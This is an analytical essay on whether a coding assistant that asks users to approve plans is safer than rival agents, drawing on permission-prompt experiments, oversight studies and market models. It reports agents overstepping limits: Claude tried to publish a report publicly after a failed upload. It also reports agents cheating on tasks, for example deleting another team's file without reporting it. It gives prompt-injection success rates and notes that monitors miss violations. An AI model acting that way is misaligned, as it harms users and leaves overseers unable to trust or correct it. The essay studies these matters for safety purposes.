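Anthropic ran the most direct test of an approval step. Before changing Claude Code's default, it tested whether auto mode, its automated check, was at least as safe as an average user clicking through permission prompts. Auto mode checks each action Claude proposes and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

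Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no damage.

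The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rejection rate also fell during sessions, from about 17% for dangerous commands that came early to about 5% for those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode did equally well throughout.

By Anthropic's counts, the testers would have added little to the check. They caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. Together, the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone. If the testers had caught these 116 commands at the same rate as the others, they would have caught about 16, so the commands that auto mode missed were apparently hard for people to spot too.

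In the coding example, whether having users approve each command is safer depends on what the rival sells. Of 1,000 dangerous commands, all 1,000 would run in a product with no check, about 864 in a product whose users approve each command, and about 110 in a product with Anthropic's automated check. An entrant that relied on user approval alone would therefore be slightly safer than a rival with no check, but would let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as a rival with a check as good as Anthropic's.

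Real users may do better than the testers, because a tester loses nothing if a test environment breaks, while a programmer may have to answer to a manager for lost customer records. The decline over a session is also uncertain, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The figures for early and late prompts therefore come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since business customers who adopt auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review. Even so, real programmers would have to be several times more alert than the testers to approach 89%.

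A check's performance also depends on how many safe commands it allows, because a check that blocked everything would stop 100% of dangerous commands. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions had at least one blocked action, which suggests that the check allows most work to proceed.

Anthropic then compared the two modes in real use. From May to June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 was an easily reversed change to local files, 7 was something like deleting rows from a live database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action of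 severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

These percentages are not accident rates, because they cover only flagged sessions. Suppose that 1,000 sessions in each mode include six harmful ones, and that the safety systems flag 95 manual sessions and 250 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones. The harmful shares of flagged sessions would then be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally safe. Anthropic's systems may flag both modes alike, which would make the comparison fairer. But users also chose their own mode, and some may approve commands by hand because their work is dangerous. The comparison agrees with the experiment but adds little to it.

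### What a rejection shows

The entrant's assistant, however, asks users to approve a plan rather than single commands, and people seem to treat the two differently. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of its requests for permission to act.

Neither figure measures how many dangerous proposals people catch, because a rejection rate also counts the harmless proposals they turn down. Suppose two of 1,000 permission requests are dangerous. A reviewer who rejects both, along with 28 harmless requests, perhaps because those commands would take too long, has a 3% rejection rate. Someone who rejects 3% of requests at random has the same rate but will approve both dangerous ones about 94% of the time. Most of Claude's requests are probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledged, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them.

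A high rejection rate is also ambiguous, because users may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. The plan may solve the wrong problem, or they may prefer another method or have changed their minds. If 20 plans in 1,000 contained a dangerous step and users rejected 39% of plans for unrelated reasons, they would stop about eight of the 20 by chance, and Claude might then include the same step in a revised plan.

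To measure whether review works, a researcher has to know which proposals were bad. In Anthropic's experiment on permission requests, these were known, and testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. That is higher than the rate at which ordinary users reject requests in general, so the testers were probably not clicking entirely blindly. Researchers could run a matching experiment on plans by inserting a dangerous step into some of them and counting the objections.

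The 39% does at least rule out the main worry in the previous sections, that a programmer approves every plan without reading it. Plans may get more attention because they cover matters on which people already have opinions, and because people have to review them much less often than individual actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a model to sort the decisions in each. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction from a user set off about ten actions by Claude.

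Approving a plan has its own weakness, because the agent may depart from it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. But in an incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt. A person reviewing a plan to upload the report would have had no reason to object, because the dangerous step arose only after the upload failed.

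Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a company's customers depend on. This advice is compatible with its experiment. An engineer examining one change to a live payment system knows what could go wrong and has a reason to look for it, unlike a tester on the sixtieth prompt of the day. The automated check also missed 11% of commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous.

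### When people improve an AI's decisions

Experiments on people working with AI help explain when human review is worth having. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect and combine results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

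For premise 3, the important comparison is between an AI with a reviewer and an AI without one, since the rival sells the latter. Whether the reviewer helps seems to depend on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in the same team's earlier analysis of 106 experiments, people who outperformed the AI scored 0.46 higher with it than alone. When the AI was better, the pair scored 0.54 lower than the AI alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the losses in that analysis were in tasks where people made decisions, while pairs gained in tasks where they created something. Approving a command is a decision, often about code that the AI understands better than the reviewer.

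These averages mostly measure the quality of ordinary work, and a reviewer who slightly lowers that quality might still prevent a rare disaster. Even so, the averages give the entrant little reason to assume that adding a person helps. Vaccaro and colleagues did find better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. The finding is exploratory, because those experiments may have differed in other ways, but it favours a design in which the programmer decides what the software should do and leaves the commands to the agent and an automated check.

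Reviewers also have to look for the right thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some of the faults were silent, meaning the code still passed the visible checks. The participants fixed 28 of 71 silent faults. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in their work at four or five out of five.

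Few of the misses came from people who made only the compulsory check. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant made a further check, but many of these were generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have revealed the mistake, because the balance should have been zero. In 35 of the 71 cases, participants produced evidence like this that could reveal the fault, but in five of those they did not notice what it meant.

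Participants did better when they spent more time on a task and when they knew more about programming. They spent 10.8 minutes on average on the tasks where they found the fault and 5.8 on those where they missed it. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Participants fixed 28% of the faults in the first round and about half in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, and one of the 11 that came after the agent had done a task correctly in between. The second group included only six people, so the drop may be partly chance.

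The better the agent, the more correct results its users see between failures, and the less carefully they check them. Mitchell and colleagues add that long use of automated systems erodes the skills reviewers need. That could favour the entrant over several years, if programmers who discuss plans keep a better understanding of their own software than those who only receive reports. The experiments above were too short to test this.

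Showing people more of the agent's reasoning has had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies, mostly at Microsoft, of an agent that operates a web browser and already let users edit its plan and approve irreversible actions. In the first study, people working with the agent still got the wrong answer in ten of twelve attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The researchers then compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of its process and the most with a list of the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

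In the third study, a new display that set out the requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster. It did not make them meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident in the answer than before. Each study had twelve participants, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still, they are a reason for caution about applying Ought's idea by simply showing customers the process, because a sensible-looking sequence of steps can reassure a user who has not checked any of them.

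Users may catch more errors by taking part in the work than by reading about it. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) tested an agent that does spreadsheet work in steps the user can inspect and redirect. The 16 participants found errors that a review at the end would have missed. But *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), an experiment with an AI assistant for everyday tasks, found that users sometimes made a good plan worse when they helped to write it. Taking part while the agent carried out the plan clearly improved results in only one task, where users could correct the agent's choice of the wrong travel itinerary.

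It also helps if reviewers form their own view first. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared two ways of combining human and AI judgment, using ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. In one, a person saw the AI's advice and then decided. In the other, a person and the AI judged each case separately, and a second person settled any disagreement. Separate judgments were about 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall, but they required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

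However, the gain came from accepting the AI's correct answers more often, whereas an approval step is meant to catch its wrong ones. When the AI was wrong and disagreed with the first person, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time. People who had made their own correct judgment before receiving wrong advice kept it 80% of the time. A company that mainly wants to catch the AI's mistakes might therefore do better to ask programmers what changes they expect before showing them the plan.

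The effort it takes to object also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. If a programmer can approve a plan with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it, the design encourages approval.

### Review that could support premise 3

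Having people approve every command is the weakest basis for thinking a more human-reviewed design is safer. People catch few dangerous commands this way and get worse with practice, and an automated check does the job far better. An entrant whose product differs from its rival's only in its permission prompts should assume that the product is barely safer than one with no check.

Reviewing finished code can catch a meaningful share of mistakes if the reviewer knows the subject, has time, and tests the requirements the code might have broken. It suits work the team can undo, but it cannot bring back deleted records. The rival's customers can review finished code too, so the entrant gains from such review only if its product makes these tests easier or more common.

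Approving a plan is more likely to work, because it happens before any damage and draws on facts that the customer knows and the model may lack, such as which records the firm must keep by law. The evidence for it is indirect, though, because a rejected plan may not have been dangerous. Plan approval should work best when the plan is short, names anything irreversible and lists its assumptions, and when the assistant needs new approval for anything the plan did not cover. A separate approval for irreversible actions could also work if such requests are rare enough for people to read them. Claude Code already combines software checks with human review to some extent, since its auto mode goes back to prompting the user after it has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

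Plan approval is no substitute for an automated check. Suppose that of every 100 serious mistakes, 50 begin with a plan to do the wrong thing and 50 with a dangerous command that was not in any plan. Suppose programmers catch 30% of the bad plans, and an automated check stops 89% of the dangerous commands but none of the bad plans. A rival with the check but no plan approval would let through about 56 mistakes. An entrant with plan approval but no check would let through 85, and an entrant with both would let through about 41. The 30% is a guess. The entrant could measure the real rate before launch by planting a faulty step in some of the plans it shows to test users and counting how many object.

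## Whether the rival's design would differ, and for how long

An entrant that combines plan approval with an automated check has a safer product than a rival with the check alone, but loses that advantage if the rival adds plan approval. Premises 2 and 4 concern products that nobody has built yet. According to premise 2, the rival's product would be more autonomous and less reviewed, and according to premise 4, that difference would last.

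### What the customers would have used

Suppose the entrant launches its coding assistant in January 2027 and a software team uses it for three years. Without the launch, the team would have used whatever the rival sold in 2027, 2028 and 2029. Looking at the rival's agent on launch day gives only a first guess at what the team would have used over those years.

The guess should also cover how these customers would have set up the agent. When Anthropic made an automated check the default in Claude Code on 14 August 2026, it left the check optional on its Enterprise plan to give administrators time to review the change. In October it promised to email those administrators before the default changed for their organisations. An entrant that sells to banks but compares its assistant with the default for individual programmers will overestimate the design gap.

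Customers can also loosen a product's restrictions. Until August, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they told it not to. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off the permission prompts or chosen not to be asked again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. A company that read only the documentation would have thought nearly all of these users were approving every command.

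The entrant will also never see the rival's product as it would have been without the launch. Suppose the rival adds an approval step in 2028. If it did so because large customers demanded one, it would have added the step anyway, and from then on the entrant's customers gain nothing from having chosen the assistant. If it was instead losing customers to the entrant, then without the launch those customers would still be using an unreviewed agent in 2028, and the launch is still protecting them. The two products look equally alike in both cases, so their similarity alone does not prove that premise 4 has failed.

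The entrant therefore has to forecast, and it can use evidence of how much AI companies differ at any one time and how quickly their products change.

### How far vendors differ

Agents from different developers differ greatly in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks, according to one test in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026. An agent cheats if it finds a shortcut that satisfies the measure of success without doing the job properly, or if it crosses a boundary it should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

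Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios and ran each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in between 8.0% and 19.5%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order of the best few models means little, but they are too narrow to explain the difference between 4% and 50%.

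A model that rarely cheats may still be weak in other ways. Google's newest models were among the strongest on a different Gray Swan test, which measures whether an attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. Measured cheating rates also depend on how testers detect cheating. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to look for actions that broke an evaluation's rules, and it treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some.

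The main limitation for premise 2 is that Gray Swan tested models, while the premise is about products. The entrant and the rival both rent their models. If they rent the same one, both products start with the same tendency to cheat, and the tracker's results are no reason to think either is safer. If they rent different ones, the choice of model is part of the design gap, perhaps a large part.

But that part of the gap can disappear quickly, because two versions from one company can differ as much as models from two companies. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic was still recommending in August for long unattended tasks, cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. A rival that rented Gemini 3.8 Flash could cut its cheating rate by 87% by switching to Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated in 8.0% of runs, without redesigning its own product. The switch might raise its costs, since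 Flash is Google's name for its smaller and cheaper models.

Better models also leave less cheating for human reviewers to catch. Suppose programmers who approve plans stop 30% of cheating. In 1,000 runs like Gray Swan's, they would stop about 153 cases with a model that cheats as often as Grok 4.7, and about 12 with one that cheats as often as Opus 5.5. Everyday work presumably offers fewer chances to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios, so both numbers would be lower, but the first would still be about twelve times the second. So the benefit of the entrant's approval step could shrink even if neither company changed its design.

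### When the rival is more cautious

Premise 2 can also be wrong about which product is safer. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for MAI, the models it trains itself. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, told Reuters that the code was a constitution of sorts for future models, according to *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft puts human control ahead of a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. The draft requires a model to let people shut it down, and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules to finish it.

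The last rule is relevant to the coding example because a model that followed Microsoft's draft would have stopped when the upload failed in the Anthropic incident, instead of trying to publish the report on a public site, whether or not anybody had approved a plan. Microsoft also sells a coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, which includes MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, a Microsoft model that appears on the same website as Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*.

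If a rival's product had two serious accidents per team each year and the entrant's had three, the launch would do harm even among the customers it diverted from the rival. With 80 diverted teams and 20 new ones, it would cause 80 extra accidents a year in the first group and 60 in the second. The entrant has to check whether the particular rival its customers would have used cares less about safety, because a founder who cares about safety may naturally assume that competitors do.

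The draft is weak evidence about Microsoft's products in 2026. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that it is meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond, and that Microsoft opened it to public consultation first, so it may change. Hennis (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that it covers only Microsoft's own models, not the other companies' models it hosts. For an entrant that expects to compete with Microsoft until 2030, though, the draft may be more informative than a test of the models Microsoft sells today.

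### Users are moving towards more autonomy

Usage data give some idea of how fast a design can go out of date. Cursor's coding tool offers both autocomplete, which suggests the next few words of code while a programmer types, and agents, which carry out whole tasks. In *The third era of AI software development*, a company post from early 2026, Truell reported that autocomplete users outnumbered agent users 2.5 to 1 in March 2025, but that about a year later agent users outnumbered autocomplete users 2 to 1. Agent use grew more than fifteenfold over that period.

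Truell expected the next change, to cloud agents, to come even faster. Agents on the programmer's own computer keep the programmer involved at every step, while cloud agents run on separate machines for hours and then return logs, video recordings and a working preview for review. Cloud agents already produced 35% of the code changes that Cursor's staff merged, and Truell thought they would do the vast majority of development work within another year. Cursor had launched its cloud agents the day before, so the forecast also promoted a new product, and the figures for the previous year are better evidence.

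A company that launched a cautious autocomplete tool in March 2025 would have been competing for most of the market. A year later, most of the customers it hoped to divert would have been using agents. Its tool would have differed much more from the alternative, but fewer of those customers would have accepted a tool that only completes lines. So as a market moves towards autonomy, premise 2 becomes easier to satisfy, but premise 1 becomes harder.

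Individual Claude Code users move in the same direction as they gain experience. Anthropic's February 2026 study of the product, reprinted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), measured how often people let it run without approving anything. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. People with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. The default then required manual approval, and Anthropic cautioned that part of the rise may reflect people adjusting the settings to suit preferences they already had. People who dislike working this way may also have stopped using Claude Code before their 750th session, which would make experience seem to matter more than it does.

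Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for people who had used it for ten sessions. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. That could be a reasonable way to supervise an agent, but it works only if somebody is watching and can interrupt before the agent does irreversible damage, such as deleting records.

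These patterns matter for the forecast because many users are still new. Anthropic found that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with some coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. A team that adopts the rival's agent in 2027 might manually approve most of its actions at first and very few by 2029. A survey of the rival's current customers, many of them beginners, would therefore overstate how much review the entrant's customers would eventually have done.

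Anthropic's February study also suggests that autonomy could keep rising even if models stopped improving. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code (the top 0.1%) grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45, without jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic concluded that models could already handle more independence than users gave them. But the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* noted that, on complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. A rival's agent built on such a model would sometimes stop and ask even if the rival had never designed it to.

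In Cursor's 2026 data, 86.6% of the most active users had started a conversation with one agent while another was running, compared with 25.2% of users in the band just above the median. Someone who runs several agents at once has less time to read each plan. An entrant that expects to sell to such people should assume that they would have worked with very little review with the rival's product, and that they will resist an assistant that keeps stopping.

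### Two companies arrive at a similar check

The products have also become more alike. Claude Code's default changed from a person approving each action to software approving it, and in October 2026 Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would make the same change for individual and team customers. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable mode called Auto-review. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes it as handing final approval to a separate review agent.

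People who had switched off Claude Code's prompts had no check at all, so the new default adds one for those who adopt it. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check also caught many more dangerous commands than people did. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepted that it was better than asking people to keep clicking through prompts.

Similar designs can perform differently. In a test Anthropic commissioned, attackers hid instructions in material the agents read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models with the automated check, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that difference came from the models, since only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models with no check. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, so this comparison is out of date.

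An entrant that launched in early 2026 with an automated check as its main advantage would have lost that advantage by the end of the summer. Approval of plans is more likely to remain distinctive, because neither company's automated check lets a programmer decide whether moving the customer records is a good idea.

### Why a market might close the gap

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt explained why deliberate investment in an application may make little lasting difference. In what they called swamping, a company's contribution becomes trivial compared with everyone else's. This can happen because the market has already filled the best opportunities, or because automation later makes the same work so cheap that anyone can repeat it. Substitution happens when the contribution displaces work that somebody would have done for profit. The application's development then returns to its earlier course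 unless the company keeps investing.

The rival could have a coding agent copy the entrant's approval screen in an afternoon. If the rival was already planning such a screen, the entrant's launch might bring it forward by only a few months. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also warned that work can become irrelevant as the underlying technology changes, as happened to earlier machine translation tools when deep learning arrived. The entrant's product is mostly scaffolding, and they preferred investments that survive these changes, such as high-quality datasets, to improvements in the scaffolding around a particular model.

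Some people who think about where to direct money for AI safety make a related argument. Safety work protects an AI company's brand and helps it avoid lawsuits and regulation, so the company will fund it until another dollar spent on safety earns no more than another dollar spent on making models more capable. If an outsider does some of the commercially useful work first, the company can spend less on it, and the total amount of safety work barely changes. The outsider adds something only by doing the work better than commercial motives would require, or by doing work that no company would pay for.

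In the coding example, if software teams will pay more for plan approval, the rival has a reason to add it, which would remove the difference between the designs. If teams won't pay more, the difference remains, but the entrant has trouble selling its assistant. The design argument therefore works only for a product that buyers will choose but competitors see too little value in copying.

If the two products would use different models, the market would probably close that gap. On Cursor's own coding test, Grok 4.7 scored 46.0% at an average cost of $6.88 per task, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 50.0% at $2.85. A rival that cared only about performance and price would already prefer Opus 5.5, which cheated about a twelfth as often as Grok 4.7 in Gray Swan's test. An entrant that chose Opus 5.5 for safety reasons would therefore gain no lasting advantage. But the market does not always favour the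 safest model. Gemini 4 Neon had the top score on Cursor's test, 63.7%, and cheated about twice as often as Opus 5.5.

Accidents also change what is commercially useful. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the attack gave AI companies stronger commercial reasons to invest in security. A widely reported loss of customer records could give makers of coding agents similar reasons, and the rival might add an approval step within weeks. Some people who make the budget argument also suggest that preventing small accidents may delay the response to larger dangers, because companies and governments act only after visible failures. This is a minor concern for one entrant with a few hundred customers, since the rival's remaining customers would still have accidents. It would matter more for a product that most of the market used.

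### Why the gap might stay open

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggested that the market might take a year or two to compensate for a deliberate push, and customers are safer in the meantime. Even if a company would have appeared anyway, starting it six months earlier can make a difference when the technology is changing this quickly. Profitable gaps can also stay open for a long time. Programmers had been able to take card payments online for years before Stripe, founded in 2010, made it easy, even though the potential reward for doing so was obvious.

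The timing of a temporary difference can matter as much as its length. Suppose that in 2027 many firms first give agents access to live databases, before the firms have reliable backups. A year of plan approval might then prevent more permanent losses than three years would after backups had become routine. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt made the same point about applications that arrive just before people need them for a major challenge. Almost any founder can believe that now is the crucial moment, so an entrant that relies on this argument should be able to name the period and explain why it is more dangerous than the years that follow.

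The design differences that last longest should be those that the market rewards poorly. When an agent destroys a firm's records, some of the loss falls on the people described in them, who neither chose nor paid for the product. Software teams will therefore pay for less protection than everyone affected would want, and the rival has little reason to supply more. The entrant can supply it if its owners accept lower profits or if a funder makes up the difference. A requirement that slows the assistant down mainly to protect outsiders will probably remain distinctive for years, but the entrant's own sales staff will constantly push to weaken it.

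Some human involvement doesn't reduce sales. In Cursor's June 2026 data on cloud agents, about a third of the conversations with a single user instruction led to a proposed code change, compared with more than four in five of those with twelve or more exchanges. Teams accepted 67% of the proposals from the short conversations and 59% from the long ones, so roughly 22% of the short conversations and at least 47% of the long ones ended in an accepted change. People may have stayed longer in conversations that were going well, and correcting an agent is different from reviewing its work for safety. But if user involvement produces more usable code, the rival will also encourage it, and the entrant can't expect this difference between them to last.

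Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also noted that someone can use market forces by showing that an application is valuable, which gives others a reason to build it. The entrant would then lose its advantage over the rival, but its effect would continue. Whether this helps depends on whether the rival would have discovered the demand anyway.

### Drift by the entrant

The gap between the two designs can also close because the entrant changes its own. Critics say that safety-minded AI companies have a very poor record of keeping to their aims, and that almost all of them end up making things worse. On this view, a founder's present intentions are weak evidence of what the company will sell in three years, after it has hired a sales team and raised money from investors who expect growth.

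Defenders of such companies reply that there are too few examples to establish a pattern. The most prominent is Anthropic, which began as a safety company and now speeds up frontier development, but has also used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Defenders add that grant-funded researchers also have bad incentives, such as pleasing funders and pursuing prestigious publications, and can spend years on the wrong problem without finding out. A company finds out sooner because customers stop paying. They therefore see some drift as a correction, since the original plan may have been poor.

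The reply is a fair defence of founding companies, but it gives premise 4 little support. Customers pay for what is useful to them, so the entrant can learn from falling sales that its approval step is annoying, but not that the step was preventing harm to somebody else. A few bad examples are also enough to make a forecast uncertain, even if they don't prove that drift is typical.

As their agents improved, two safety-minded companies reduced how often their products ask for human approval, Elicit in its research tools and Anthropic in Claude Code. Neither change proves that the company abandoned its aims, and Anthropic had evidence that its new default was safer. But an entrant whose case depends on people approving plans should take into account that companies with similar concerns made this change.

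The entrant can distinguish a correction from drift if it chooses a measure before launch. It might record what share of planted faults its whole product catches, and test every later version the same way. If it removes an approval step and the share stays the same or rises, it has improved the design. If the share falls and the company keeps the change because sales rose, the product has drifted, whatever explanation the company gives. Publishing the results would discourage drift, although later managers could stop publishing them.

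### A gap that halves every year

The faster the gap shrinks, the less it matters. If a fraction *r* of the gap survives from each year to the next, and the number of diverted customers stays the same, their total benefit over all future years is the first year's benefit multiplied by 1/(1 − *r*). The multiplier is 4 when three-quarters of the gap survives each year, 2 when half survives, and about 1.3 when a quarter survives. An entrant whose advantage halves every year therefore gives its diverted customers only twice the first year's protection in total, however long it stays in business.

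In the earlier example, a team had five accidents a year with the agent and three with the assistant, so the launch prevented 160 accidents a year among 80 diverted teams and caused 60 among 20 new ones. If the gap between the two designs halves each year, the launch prevents 160 accidents in the first year, then 80, 40, 20 and 10. That is 310 over five years, compared with 800 if the gap stays the same.

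The new customers make the result worse because their accidents do not fall in the same way. The table gives the net number of accidents the launch prevents each year under four assumptions. A negative number means the launch causes more accidents than it prevents.

| What happens to the gap | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stays at two accidents | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 500 |
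| It halves because the rival's agent would have improved anyway | 100 | 20 | −20 | −40 | −50 | 10 |
| It halves because the entrant's assistant gets worse | 100 | 0 | −50 | −75 | −87.5 | −112.5 |
| It halves as in the second row, but the new customers would gradually have adopted the agent | 100 | 60 | 32.5 | 16.9 | 8.6 | 218 |

In the second row, almost the whole benefit disappears. The diverted share needed to reduce accidents rises from 60% in the first year to 75% in the second and 86% in the third, so a share of 80% is enough for only two years. In the third row, the gap shrinks at the same speed, but the result is worse because the entrant's new customers use an increasingly dangerous product. An entrant should therefore worry more about drift in its own design than about an equal improvement in the rival's.

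The last row relaxes the assumption that teams that write code by hand would have continued to do so. Given how quickly Cursor's users moved to agents, many of these teams would probably have bought the rival's product a little later. If half of those still without an agent would have adopted the rival's product each year, the 20 new customers become 10 in the second year and 5 in the third, and the rest count as diverted. The launch then prevents more accidents than it causes in every year, but by a shrinking margin. Quick adoption of agents has offsetting effects, since it may shorten the time the design gap lasts but also leaves fewer customers who would have used no agent.

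These rates are all invented, but the entrant can replace them with its own estimates. It should start from the gap it expects on the launch date. If the assistant takes a year to build and the rival's agent improves in the meantime, the gap at launch is one accident instead of two. Under the second row's assumptions, the launch would then prevent a net 20 accidents in its first year and cause a net 165 over the following four.

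## How rivals respond to a more cautious product

The five-year estimates above assumed that the rival would develop its agent the same way with or without the launch. But once the entrant sells an assistant that waits for approval, the rival faces a new competitor and keeps a different set of customers, so a different design may become its most profitable one. Its agent could end up more or less cautious than it would have been without the entrant.

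This change affects only the customers the rival keeps, who usually outnumber those who switched to the entrant. In the earlier example, the launch prevented a net 100 accidents a year among the entrant's 100 teams. Suppose the rival still serves 500 teams, each with five accidents a year. If it drops a safeguard in response and the rate rises to 5.2, the extra 100 accidents cancel the gain. If it copies part of the entrant's design and the rate falls to 4.8, the total prevented rises to 200 a year.

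A rival can have commercial reasons either to copy the entrant's approval step or to move further away from it. Copying may win back teams that left to get that step. A rival that moves away gives up on those teams and builds for the ones that hate interruptions, which the entrant cannot easily serve. The comparison counts only changes that the launch causes, which excludes an approval step that the rival's own customers would have demanded anyway.

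### Two products on a line

Economists often study this choice with Harold Hotelling's 1929 model, in which buyers live along a line and two sellers decide where to stand. Hotelling thought the sellers would cluster in the middle. In *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* (1979), d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse found a flaw in his argument and showed that the sellers move as far apart as they can in a slightly different version of the model.

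In the coding example, a product's position on the line can stand for its autonomy, from 0 (it asks before every step) to 1 (it never asks). Every software team buys one product, and the teams' preferred levels of autonomy are spread evenly along the line. A mismatch costs a team money, in proportion to the square of the distance between the product and the team's preferred level. A team that wants 0 and gets 1 loses $120 a month, while a team whose product is half the line away loses $30. Suppose that a perfectly matched product is worth $150 a month to any team and that serving another team costs the seller nothing.

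A rival with no competitor does best at 0.5, because no team is then more than half the line away and the rival can charge $120 and still sell to everyone. Suppose the entrant then launches at 0. If the rival stays where it is, both firms cut prices to win the teams between them until neither would gain from a further change, which happens at $50 for the entrant's assistant and $70 for the rival's agent. A team with a preference of 5/12 is then indifferent, because the assistant costs it $50 plus about $21 in mismatch and the agent costs it $70 plus about $1. The entrant gets the 5/12 of teams below that point, and the rival gets the other 7/12.

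Average autonomy falls from 0.5 to about 0.29, since 5/12 of the teams use a product with autonomy 0 and 7/12 use one with autonomy 0.5. If harm rises with the square of autonomy, average harm falls from 0.25 to about 0.15. An entrant that assumed the rival would keep its current product would expect this result.

But the rival can earn more by moving, and its income rises all the way to the end of the line. Under d'Aspremont and colleagues' formulas, a rival at position *r* has a market share of (4 − *r*)/6 and charges $40 × *r*(4 − *r*). If it moves from 0.5 to 1, it loses a seventh of its customers but raises its price by about 70%, because the two products no longer compete closely for the same teams.

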